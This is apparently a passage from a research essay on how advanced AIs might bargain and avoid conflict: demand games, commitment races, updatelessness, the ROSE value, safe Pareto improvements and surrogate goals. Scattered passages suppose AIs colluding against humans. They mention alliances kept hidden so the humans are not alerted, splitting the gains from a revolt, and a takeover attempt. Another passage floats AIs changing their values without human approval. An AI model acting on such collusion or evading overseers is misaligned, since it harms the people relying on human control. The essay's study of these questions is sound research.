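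DiGiovanni's conclusion requires some connection between what agents want and how they reason about agreements. For example, an AI might tend to find a rule convincing when the rule favors its own goals. But the connection could be weak. If a company trains one base model into several products, they might end up with different goals but still reason in much the same way. Such AIs are the best candidates for agreeing on a rule despite this difference.

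The AIs would also need to know how to act on their similarity. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which concerns cooperation across the universe, says that correlation should change people's behavior only if correlated agents with different values exist and people can find out what those values are, how common each is, and what concrete actions follow. AIs in the same data centers might meet the first three conditions more easily than humans thinking about distant civilizations. To work out which actions follow, they would still need a rule for weighing one goal against another.

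### Can the AIs check how correlated they are?

An AI that relies on correlation needs to estimate what the other AIs would do under each of its options. Experience can correct only some of these estimates, because the AI chooses one option and never sees what the others would have done if it had chosen differently.

Suppose Alice considers defecting with probability 4/7 in the lopsided dilemma. She thinks there is only a 30% chance that Bob would cooperate if she adopted this policy. Her expected payoff would then be about 3.9, less than the 4 she expects from defecting outright, so she defects. Bob thinks he would have cooperated if she had adopted the policy, but he correctly expects her to defect, so he defects too. Both get 4 instead of about 7.7. Each predicted the other's actual choice correctly, so they can't learn from the outcome who had the better estimate of what Bob would have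 done if Alice had adopted the policy.

In this sense, the correlation between two AIs is partly subjective. They could agree about every fact they can test and still disagree about how closely their decisions are linked. *Anthropic decision theory* discusses a related possibility called "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how an agent's decision relates to those of others, and they are true if the agents believe them. Agents who never came to believe in such a link might not be making any mistake that experience could reveal.

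The worry is least serious for exact copies and more serious for AIs with different goals and training, which are the ones that need a rule for dividing gains. Skeptics must assume that general reasoning skill doesn't determine an AI's estimates about untried options. That assumption is uncertain, since the methods that best predict how programs actually behave might also lead AIs to similar estimates.

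AIs that interact often could test their estimates by occasionally trying an option they would normally reject. This might reveal a better arrangement, but an unexpected defection could ruin one that was working. AIs allied against humans would have few chances to practice, because a failed attempt could alert the humans.

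## Why would AIs that can bind themselves still make incompatible demands?

Advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves far more reliably than people can, for example by altering their own code. Such an AI could make a demand that it cannot take back, or promise to cooperate only with AIs that cooperate in return. These abilities give each AI a reason to fix its demand before it knows what the other will ask for, even though a fight over the division would leave both with less than they could have had.

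### A demand game

Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power to divide, and both can use all of it. Each binds itself to ask for either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both ask for 40, they share the remaining 20 equally. If both ask for 60, they fight and get nothing. A's payoff comes first:

| | B asks for 40 | B asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
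| **A asks for 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Asking for 40 is the equivalent of swerving. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will yield by asking for 40. A's expected payoffs are:

- asking for 60: 60*p*
- asking for 40: 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 10*p*

Asking for 60 is better when *p* is above 0.8. If A and B both put *p* at 0.85, each expects 51 from asking for 60 and 48.5 from asking for 40. Both ask for 60 and get nothing. Each would have preferred any of the other three outcomes, including the one in which it gets only 40.

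Neither AI miscalculated. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains such cases by distinguishing what is best in hindsight from what is best given an agent's uncertainty when it chooses. Some deal is always better in hindsight than a fight, but a fight can still be worth risking under that uncertainty.

How much risk is worth taking depends on how much each AI would lose in a fight. If a fight left each AI with 20 units instead of none, asking for 60 would be better whenever *p* was above 2/3. If it also destroyed 50 units that each AI already owned, *p* would have to be above 0.9. The risk worth taking also depends on the AIs' goals. An AI that needs 60 units to finish a project, and has no use for fewer, loses nothing by asking for 60, even if the other AI will almost certainly refuse to yield.

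### What correlation can fix

Decision correlation is very effective at preventing incompatible demands in this game. If A is certain that B will make the same demand as A, then A expects 50 from asking for 40 and nothing from asking for 60, so it asks for 40.

Even a slight chance that two AIs reason alike can make the lower demand better. Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *r*, because they reason alike, and that B will otherwise yield, by asking for 40, with probability 0.85. A then expects 51(1 − *r*) from asking for 60 and 50*r* + 48.5(1 − *r*) from asking for 40. Asking for 40 is better once *r* is above about 0.05. Even if A were sure that a dissimilar B would yield, A should ask for 40 when *r* is above 1/6.

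However, this relies on both AIs regarding 60 as the hard demand and 40 as the soft one. Suppose instead that A supplied 60 of the 100 units and thinks each AI should get back what it put in. A could have asked for 80, so it regards 60 as a moderate demand. B thinks they should split the units equally, so it regards 50 as moderate. Each reasons that if it makes a moderate demand, the other will too. Both are right, but A demands 60 and B demands 50, which adds up to 110.

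Correlation might even make this clash more likely, since it makes each AI more confident that the other will accept a moderate demand. The AIs would avoid the clash if they shared a whole procedure for choosing the division, but even very capable AIs might not share one.

### Commitments with conditions

Binding conditional promises don't remove the difficulty either. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* considers commitment devices that work much like the programs that read each other's code. If neither agent has private information, such devices always make an efficient equilibrium available. If they do, a second device can help by revealing an agent's private information only to another agent that would reveal its own and cooperate.

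The agents can still fail to reach an efficient equilibrium if they choose strategies from different efficient equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this miscoordination. It can happen when both want the same outcome, as when two people try to meet in New York without having agreed on a place, or in a bargaining problem such as Chicken. In the demand game, A could bind itself to take 60 if B's device accepts 40 and to fight otherwise, while B makes the same commitment with the roles swapped. Either device would work well with a partner that accepted 40, but together they produce a fight.

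An AI might refuse 40 units even when the alternative is nothing. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that an AI might be committed to rejecting offers it considers unfair, which makes it harder to exploit. It could acquire this commitment in a training environment that resembles evolution, or by imitating people who behave this way. The AI or its overseers could also adopt the commitment deliberately, to get ahead of other AIs.

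### Commitment races

The last possibility is an example of a commitment race. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how agents can end up competing to limit their own options. A driver in Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees this and can still swerve. In the demand game, if A binds itself to ask for 60 and B finds out before choosing, B must choose between 40 and nothing, so it accepts 40. A therefore gets 60 by committing first, but would get only 40 if B committed to 60 first.

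Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore has a strong incentive to commit before the others do. If two of them commit without knowing about the other's commitment, neither can back down, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

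An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because the order depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits. An agent can gain this knowledge by reasoning as well as by observation, so the problem is relevant even to AIs that never communicate. If A works out that B will insist on 60, A has the same reason to yield as if B had told it. An AI that expects this might commit before thinking much about the other AI.

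An AI that can bind itself may commit before it knows enough to commit wisely. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which players do better together by continuing but each can gain by stopping early. Similarly, the agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing sooner. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was fortunate that she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

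AIs with good intentions can still make this kind of mistake. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other considers it bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up locked in a war. In the earlier example, where B can use only half of the units, A and B would each see their own demand as fair and the other's as an attack.

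### Choosing a commitment before bargaining

Kokotajlo's drivers make simple commitments that they can't adjust, whereas AIs might make much more sophisticated ones. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each AI chooses a program to bargain for it. The second begins once each AI knows which program the other has committed to.

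In the second phase, each program outputs a demand and an action to take if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If one AI locks in a demand for 50% and the other locks in a demand for 70%, bargaining fails and each AI takes the action its program specified.

A program can base its demand on what the other program would do. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands all 100 units if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Such a program takes everything from one that accepts any offer and can split the units equally with one that insists on half. But it fights a program that insists on 70, because that would leave it only 30.

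In the first phase, an AI can do three kinds of things. It can commit to a program or to a constraint on its program, such as never accepting less than half. It can open or close channels through which it learns about the other AI's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking more or developing new ways to commit.

Closing a channel can be useful because a commitment influences only those who know about it. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it has committed to one. B might use the delay to commit to a high demand, expecting A to adapt. If A shows that it won't learn about B's commitments until it has made its own, B has less to gain by committing early. Similarly, a driver in Chicken might put on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. DiGiovanni notes that closing the channel is risky, since B might do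 the same.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information, so bluffing and broken promises cannot cause conflict, as they can in James Fearon's theory of war. It doesn't assume that the AIs choose at the same time, follow any particular decision theory, or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. It leaves out reputation, because only two AIs interact at a time, and the actions of developers. Both omissions may make conflict look more likely than it is, since an AI that expects to bargain with many others might not want to be known for starting fights. But a reputation for never yielding could also be valuable, so including reputation might not make the AIs more peaceful.

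### The cost of looking first

B could try to avoid a clash by finding out what A's program will demand before choosing its own. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a follow-up post by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers the case where B can look up A's program on a server that both AIs trust. But A has an incentive to write a program that demands more if B looked before committing, because an AI that looks first probably did so to adapt its demand, and so is likely to give in.

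Suppose A thinks that B will yield with probability 0.95 if it looks first and 0.6 if it doesn't. If B looks, A expects 57 from asking for 60 and 49.5 from asking for 40. If B doesn't look, A expects 36 from asking for 60 and 46 from asking for 40. A therefore registers a program that asks for 60 if B looked and for 40 if it didn't. If B looks, it can get at most 40, by yielding. If it doesn't look, it gets 50 by asking for 40 and 60 by asking for 60.

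B can't count on this, because it doesn't know what A's program would do if B chose blindly. According to DiGiovanni, B has to choose between a safe but probably worse deal and a better deal that comes with a risk of conflict. Which it prefers depends on its values, its tolerance for risk, and its beliefs about how a conflict would turn out. (In the demand game, B also has a safe blind option, since asking for 40 never leads to a fight. When many demands are possible, B might not know which ones are safe.)

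The AIs may not reach a Nash equilibrium, because each might choose to remain uncertain about the other. People often defend the prediction of equilibrium by saying that rational players will learn what to expect from each other. But here, an AI that learns enough about the other to make that prediction sensible may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it. If both AIs stay uncertain, they can make incompatible demands, such as each asking for 60.

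### The cost of backing down

Instead of looking first, B could commit to a program that starts by demanding 60 and lowers its demand to 40 if the two programs' demands clash. This seems to let B get 60 from an AI that yields and still avoid a fight with one that insists.

DiGiovanni argues that A has the same incentive as before. A can write a program that demands more from any program that lowers its own demand after a clash. If A would otherwise have asked for 40, B gets 20 fewer units because its program is flexible. If A had more demands to choose from, it could push B down to the lowest amount that B's program accepts.

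The payoffs show why choosing between programs doesn't help. Suppose each AI chooses between a program that backs down after a clash and one that insists on 60:

| | B's program backs down | B's program insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A's program backs down** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A's program insists** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

These are exactly the payoffs of the original demand game. An AI that is more than 80% confident that the other will choose a program that backs down should choose one that insists, and two such AIs will fight. They could try to write programs that adjust to each other's adjustments, but then they would have to decide how those programs should respond to one that doesn't adjust. (Not every flexible program has this weakness, and *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) finds that under mild conditions on players' beliefs, each always prefers to use a form of renegotiation.)

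Torges makes this point more generally. If AIs try to settle a dispute about the division by first agreeing on a bargaining rule, they have to bargain over the rule, and then over any principle they use to choose that rule.

### Why updatelessness does not settle it

An updateless AI, which follows the policy that looked best from its prior beliefs, doesn't need to hurry to bind itself. It can act later as though it had already made whatever commitment its earlier self would have wanted. Some researchers have therefore suggested that updateless AIs would have no need for commitment races.

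*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts that this could prevent some foolish commitments. If two AIs clash only because one never considered another impartial way to divide the resource, that AI could adopt the other method once it thinks of it. This requires AIs that can act on their earlier beliefs and convince each other that they will. The paper regards both as big assumptions, partly because acting on new information works well in most other situations.

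Even if the assumptions hold, the AIs may still be playing Chicken. Suppose A's prior is that B will yield with probability 0.85 to an AI that asks for 60 no matter what, and that B will certainly ask for 60 if A's policy is to yield when B insists. A expects 51 from always asking for 60 and 40 from yielding when B insists, so it adopts the first policy. B has the same prior about A and does the same. When they meet, each may learn that the other is going to ask for 60. An AI that acted on this information would yield and get 40, but these two follow the policies that looked best before they learned it, so both get nothing.

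Yudkowsky rejected this description of updateless AIs as afraid of information in a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and respond however its past self would have wanted. On his view, information should harm such an agent only if another agent punishes it for knowing something, and the other agent would lose by doing so.

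Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, but said they must still decide whether to let an action depend on a particular piece of information. If A's demand depends on B's, A can avoid fights, but B may be able to exploit A. Any rule for making this trade-off depends on the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors might adopt conflicting policies. Soto's reply seems logically right to me, but it would matter much less in practice if most AIs started with priors that favored flexibility.

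Another commenter proposed that agents ignore what they observe but act on whatever they calculate. Thinking clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage, so they would have no reason to commit before thinking. Soto replied that he would follow such a rule if he were confident that everyone else would. But an agent might gain by breaking the rule and committing before it has worked out what the others will do, and the others can't be sure that nobody will try this.

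### How often would capable AIs clash?

Conflict may still be uncommon. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, DiGiovanni says he expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to specific arguments that claim to guarantee that they will. One such argument is that an AI can just commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones. That works if the other AI lowers its demand in response. But the other AI might refuse to adapt for the same reason that the first AI doesn't let its own policy depend on the other's.

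The demand game gives some support to DiGiovanni's optimism. Suppose many AIs meet in random pairs and learn from experience how often others yield. Asking for 60 has a higher average payoff than asking for 40 only when fewer than 20% of the AIs ask for 60, so the share asking for 60 moves toward 20%. At that share, both AIs ask for 60 and fight in only 4% of meetings, and the average payoff is 48, compared with 50 if everyone asked for 40. If each AI also lost 50 units it already owned in a fight, only 10% would ask for 60, and 1% of meetings would end in a fight.

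Conflicts are thus rarer in this model when they are more destructive, but they don't disappear, because if every other AI yielded, an AI would do very well by making hard demands. The low rates also depend on the AIs learning from many encounters, whereas two AIs dividing the gains from a revolt might have to get it right the first time.

Experience with humans is another reason for optimism, since threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in most societies. Kokotajlo suggests AIs might be different because they could make extreme commitments just by changing their code, and prove more easily that they had done so. Some might also be hard to retaliate against or care less about their reputations. He adds that people do fight when no authority is above them. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he describes his claims as weakly held.

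*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), made a more confident forecast. It argued that an AI can easily resist the influence of another AI's commitments by not simulating the other until it has made its own. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into a disaster.

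Soto doubts that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. A superintelligent AI could easily beat a human at Go, but a copy of itself would be much harder to beat, because the copy gets better whenever the AI does. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. Smarter AIs can find better ways to coordinate, but they can also find better ways to get a slightly larger share. Anyone who concludes that they will nearly always reach a deal is assuming that the first ability grows faster than the second. That may well be true, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

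## Can any procedure prevent or limit a bargaining failure?

Two AIs that disagree about what division is fair can still avoid conflict. Researchers have proposed some procedures that make excessive demands unprofitable and others that reduce the damage when demands are incompatible.

### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Suppose AI A proposes how to divide 100 units of computing power with AI B. If B rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If B would accept any proposal, A has a reason to demand 99 units. If B would reject anything less than an equal split, it gets nothing whenever A thinks a slightly smaller share for B is fair.

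B can instead reject unfair proposals at random, just often enough that A expects less from them than from a fair proposal. If A demands 60 units, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 units, the amount it would get for certain by demanding 50. If A demands 80, B accepts with a probability just under 5/8. Children in one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional worlds learn this rule by dividing sweets.

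The right probability of acceptance depends on what A would have without a deal. If A could keep 20 units on its own, B should accept a demand of 60 with a probability just under 3/4. If A would instead lose 50 units that it already owned, the probability can be just under 10/11. B therefore needs to know how badly a failure would hurt A.

The rule works fairly well for honest disagreements. If A sincerely believes it deserves 60 units, the two still reach a deal about five times in six. The failure rate is higher in the earlier example where B can use only 50 units. A demands 66.7 units, based on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while B thinks A should get 50, based on the Nash solution. B accepts with probability just under 3/4, so about a quarter of these negotiations fail even though both AIs follow impartial rules.

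B also has to bind itself to the rule, because each time it rejects a demand of 60, it gives up 40 units and gets nothing in return. But the main objection is that the other AI might not adapt to the rule, which DiGiovanni raises in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* against any policy of refusing unfair demands. Suppose A must choose its demand without knowing B's policy. A thinks that 90% of AIs in B's position would always accept 40 units and that the other 10% follow the rule. A expects about 59 units from demanding 60, so it makes that demand. If B follows the rule, it expects about 33 units, but it could have had 40 by accepting. A would demand less if most AIs followed the rule, but B can't make that happen alone.

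### Offers that get worse for both sides

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a method that doesn't rely on chance. In his example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, but the second thinks a fair split is 13 for itself and 11 for the first.

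If the first agent accepts 11, it rewards the second for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But the first agent can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, because the second would have done better by agreeing to 12 each. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain you consider fair.

Each agent can therefore prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides, but especially for itself. Suppose A thinks it should get 60 of the 100 units, and B thinks they should get 50 each. At each step, the AI that wrote the list gives up two units and takes one from the other. A's share comes first:

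| Step | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| 1 | 58, 39 | 49, 48 |
| 5 | 50, 35 | 45, 40 |
| 10 | 40, 30 | 40, 30 |

The lists meet at 40 units for A and 30 for B, with 30 units unused. Both get more than nothing, and A gains nothing by exaggerating. If A had started its list at 70 units for itself, the lists would have met at 30 for A and 10 for B. If A had accepted B's idea of fairness, it would have received 50.

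The AIs can waste less by using lists that penalize the other less. If each gives up ten units of its own share for every unit it removes from the other's, the lists meet at about 48.9 for A and 38.9 for B. But A then loses very little by exaggerating. If it starts at 70, its share falls only to 47.8, while B's falls to 27.8.

A commenter named Stuart proposed removing the penalty, so that each AI gets the share the other considers fair for it. A would get 50 and B would get 40, which wastes only 10 units. But A would get 50 however much it claimed, so it could threaten to raise its claim without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version keeps a small penalty to discourage this. Both AIs would also like to divide the unused units afterward, and if they expect to do so, the penalty no longer deters either of them.

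*Cooperative Oracles* later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The formal version doesn't require anyone to take part, though, and DiGiovanni thinks a confident AI might refuse. In his example, a misaligned AI, Clippy, bargains with an aligned AI, Friendly. Clippy opts out because it is very confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, doesn't mind conflict much, and worries that agreeing to the procedure would make it safe enough for Friendly to demand more.

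Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy opts out. Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out, which may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment. Even a credible promise might not be enough if Clippy is confident for other reasons that Friendly will yield. An AI that is 95% sure the other will yield expects 57 units from insisting on 60, compared with the 40 that A gets from the lists in the table.

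### The ROSE value

Yudkowsky's method assumes that each agent already has an idea of fairness. In 2022, a researcher building on his suggestion tried to provide one that doesn't reward threats, and named it the ROSE value.

In the simplest case, one player can choose among several actions and the other can only pay. The second player pays the first just enough to choose the action with the largest total payoff, and keeps the rest. The first player ends up with as much as it could get by ignoring the second's interests.

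In the earlier lawn example, the coco value gives the two neighbors 3 each because the one with the sprinkler could threaten not to water. The ROSE value gives her 1 and the other neighbor 5, because she would water the lawn anyway. Suppose she also has a button that would lower her neighbor's payoff by 10 without changing her own. Her coco value rises to 8 and her neighbor's falls to −2, but their ROSE values don't change.

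In this simple case, the ROSE value is the only solution with five properties:

- Nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone.
- The players leave no gains unused.
- Duplicate actions make no difference.
- The player who acts never loses by having more options.
- Costless ways to hurt the other player make no difference.

The result can still seem unfair. If a baker has already spent $1 on a loaf, the ROSE value gives him only about one cent for it, because the loaf is worth nothing to him unless he sells it. To recover his costs, he has to agree on a price before he bakes. An AI that had already spent resources on a joint project would have the same problem.

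The ROSE value's resistance to threats is also limited. Some conditional threats still work, and the first attempt to fix this had the same weakness. Some games have several ROSE values, so the players could disagree about which to use. One proposed solution is for them to bargain over the choice in repeated rounds, with less at stake each time, but a stubborn player could still threaten to ruin everything over a small difference.

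The ROSE value may just give AIs another rule to disagree about. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes the associated bargaining solution as using the Pareto meet minimum as its disagreement point. This minimum gives each player the lowest payoff it receives in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the example where B can use only 50 units, the minimum is 50 for A and 0 for B. Each can gain up to 50 more, so a symmetric rule gives A 75 units and B 25, which is more for A than under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

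### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different approach, called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each agent at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. The agents can benefit from it without agreeing on what is fair.

In their model, players send delegates to act for them and don't know how the delegates will play, or even how likely each possibility is. The players can change the delegates' instructions, for example by telling them to act as if the payoffs were different. A change is safe if it can't make any player worse off, whatever the delegates would have done under the original instructions.

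Suppose two parties, A and B, would go to war over a territory worth 100 to each. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 30 in the fighting, so A expects 30 from the war and B expects 10. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives A the territory with probability 0.6. A would then expect 60 and B would expect 40, and neither would have to accept the other's claim to the land. But they would need to agree on the odds, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* notes that either side might suspect the other of bluffing about its strength.

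A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An AI gives its successor an additional goal that doesn't matter to the original AI, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will target that goal instead of the ones the original AI cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post.

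Suppose B demands 20 units from A and threatens to destroy 50 of A's other units if A refuses. B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. A gives in 70% of the time, so B expects to gain 11 and A expects to lose 29. Now suppose A's successor also cares about a statue that is worthless to A, and gives in just as often when B threatens the statue. If B would lose only 9 by destroying the statue, B prefers to threaten it and expects to gain 11.3. A expects to lose only 14, because A loses nothing it values if the statue is destroyed.

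The successor has to respond to threats against the statue in the same way as threats against the units. If it gives in less often when B threatens the statue, B will go back to threatening the units. If it gives in more often, it is easier to exploit.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply safe Pareto improvements to agents that do have beliefs about one another and can read one another's programs. They add a renegotiation stage to an ordinary bargaining program, which first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and the other program can renegotiate too, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they carry it out if the proposals match. Otherwise, both programs act as they originally would have.

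DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. A demands 50%. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same incompatible demands, but then both propose attempting a takeover without doomsday devices. They still fight, but B doesn't set off the device.

The AIs might disagree about which improvement to choose, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting between the two people they represent. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Renegotiating to the third slot would help both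 people, but each assistant might prefer to propose its own favorite again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both programs. Suppose A and B clash by both asking for 60 units in the earlier demand game. A can then accept any outcome that gives B exactly 40 units and A between 40 and 60, and B can do the same in reverse. The sets overlap only where each gets 40 units, which leaves 20 unused. A keeps its chance of getting 60, because a more generous B could have included that outcome in its set.

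Their main theorem says that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by its own expectations if it adds fallback outcomes of this kind to its set. If everyone does so, each gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. That is 1 for each person in the scheduling example and 40 for each AI in the demand game. The theorem requires two assumptions about beliefs:

- Each player is certain that the others won't punish it for being able to renegotiate. If they don't reach a renegotiated outcome with it, they treat it just as they would treat its original program.
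- Each player is certain that the others won't punish it for accepting more fallback outcomes. They might add similar outcomes to their own sets, but they won't remove any.

The theorem also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, that outcomes can vary continuously, and that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to accept more outcomes.

The guarantee can be worth very little. If every division of the 100 units is possible, including one that gives everything to a single AI, the guaranteed minimum is zero for both. A guarantee of zero is still valuable if a fight would destroy units the AIs already own, but not if it would just leave them with nothing. More rounds of renegotiation might not help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players with certain beliefs will end up barely above the minimum however many rounds they have. Each player makes tiny concessions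 because it expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round.

### Why B gains nothing by insisting

Renegotiation avoids the trap that catches an AI that simply lowers its demand after a clash, because the fallback is no better for the other AI than accepting the original demand. In the demand game, suppose A asks for 60 units. B's payoff depends on A's program:

| A's program | B accepts 40 | B insists on 60 |
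|---|---|---|
| Never backs down | 40 | 0 |
| Lowers its demand to 40 after a clash | 40 | 60 |
| Renegotiates to 40 each | 40 | 40 |

If A renegotiates, B gets 40 whether it accepts or insists. A has made the clash less costly without rewarding B for causing it.

However, B also loses nothing by insisting, which creates another problem. Suppose each AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will ask for 40. Without renegotiation, each expects 42 from asking for 60 and 47 from asking for 40. Both ask for 40 and get 50. If they expect renegotiation to give them 40 each after a clash, asking for 60 is worth 54. Both then ask for 60 and end up with 40 each, which is worse than if renegotiation had never been available. (Renegotiation still improves on the clash itself. It is the original demands that have changed.)

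DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An AI might therefore take part only if the other AI demands what it would have demanded if the first had refused. He calls this condition participation independence. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that the demand also match what the other AI would have demanded if it had known in advance that the first would refuse. An AI that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second.

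DiGiovanni also says that the main algorithm in the 2024 paper needs reworking, because it offers a fallback even to programs that bargain more aggressively. A program could instead offer the fallback only to AIs that don't demand more from those willing to renegotiate. An AI that demanded more would then lose the protection that made doing so safe. This repair seems sensible, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm formally that it works.

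Both solutions require each AI to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, as Clippy had to do with Friendly. An AI might also base its demand on something much simpler, such as whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements at all. If AIs that refuse to renegotiate demand more from AIs that are willing to, the no-punishment assumption fails.

### What could prevent AIs from using these improvements?

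According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026, after holding a workshop on the subject in February. DiGiovanni writes that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but warns that early decisions by humans or AIs could prevent this.

One danger is that an early AI commits to a crude policy that leaves no room for renegotiation. Another is that developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone, the AI could no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks the exception would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers might reasonably be less confident, since a misaligned AI could try to misuse it.

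AIs could also lose their incentive to use these improvements, even if nothing forbids them. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. If it sets its demands first and plans to adopt the surrogate goal later, it can demand more, because any threats will target something it doesn't yet care about. Waiting might also weaken the incentives if one AI commits before the other, though DiGiovanni treats this as an open question. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes planned tests of whether current models reason in ways that could rule these improvements out.

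### What remains to be settled

Of these proposals, only the ROSE value is meant to specify who should get what, and AIs would still have to agree to use it instead of another rule. Random rejection and descending offers start from each AI's existing idea of fairness. They discourage inflated claims, and descending offers can also produce a compromise, but any remaining disagreement leads to failed deals or unused resources. Safe Pareto improvements only make disagreement less harmful. A and B may avoid the doomsday device, but they still disagree about the successor's values, with one wanting a half share and the other 80%.

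## What have experiments shown about dividing and coordinating?

The theory explains how AIs could disagree about a division, but not how often they would. Experiments give some idea of how often, though most tested something a little different and the clearest ones used human participants.

### People with two fair splits

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators had pairs of people bargain over how to split 100 lottery tickets. The two people sat at separate computer terminals and could send each other messages and proposals, but could not say who they were. If they agreed on a split before the deadline, they received their tickets, and otherwise they got nothing. Crawford (2013) summarizes the results in *Behavioural Economics*.

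Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a cash prize, but the prizes differed. Typically, one person could win $5 and the other $20.

Roth used tickets so that people's attitudes to risk would make no difference. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the larger amount should value 40 tickets twice as much as 20. We can therefore treat the tickets as utilities. This makes the problem symmetric, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each person 50 tickets. But that split gives one person an expected $2.50 and the other $10. Their expected winnings are equal, at $4 each, when the person with the smaller prize gets 80 tickets.

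The agreements depended on what the two people knew. In a second experiment, the prizes were in chips, which each person could later exchange for cash in private:

| What both people knew | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Only their own cash prize | Almost always 50 tickets each |
| Both cash prizes | About halfway between equal tickets and equal expected winnings |
| Both chip prizes, but not the cash value of the other's chips | Close to 50 tickets each |
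| Both chip prizes and their cash values | Roughly halfway, as with cash prizes |

With prizes of $5 and $20, halfway means about 65 tickets for the person with the smaller prize. Any theory based only on the payoffs and the available moves predicts that knowing the chip prizes should have the same effect as knowing the cash prizes. It didn't, because people cared about equal money and not about equal chips. As with the neighbors and the lawn, the fair split depended on facts that aren't in the payoff table.

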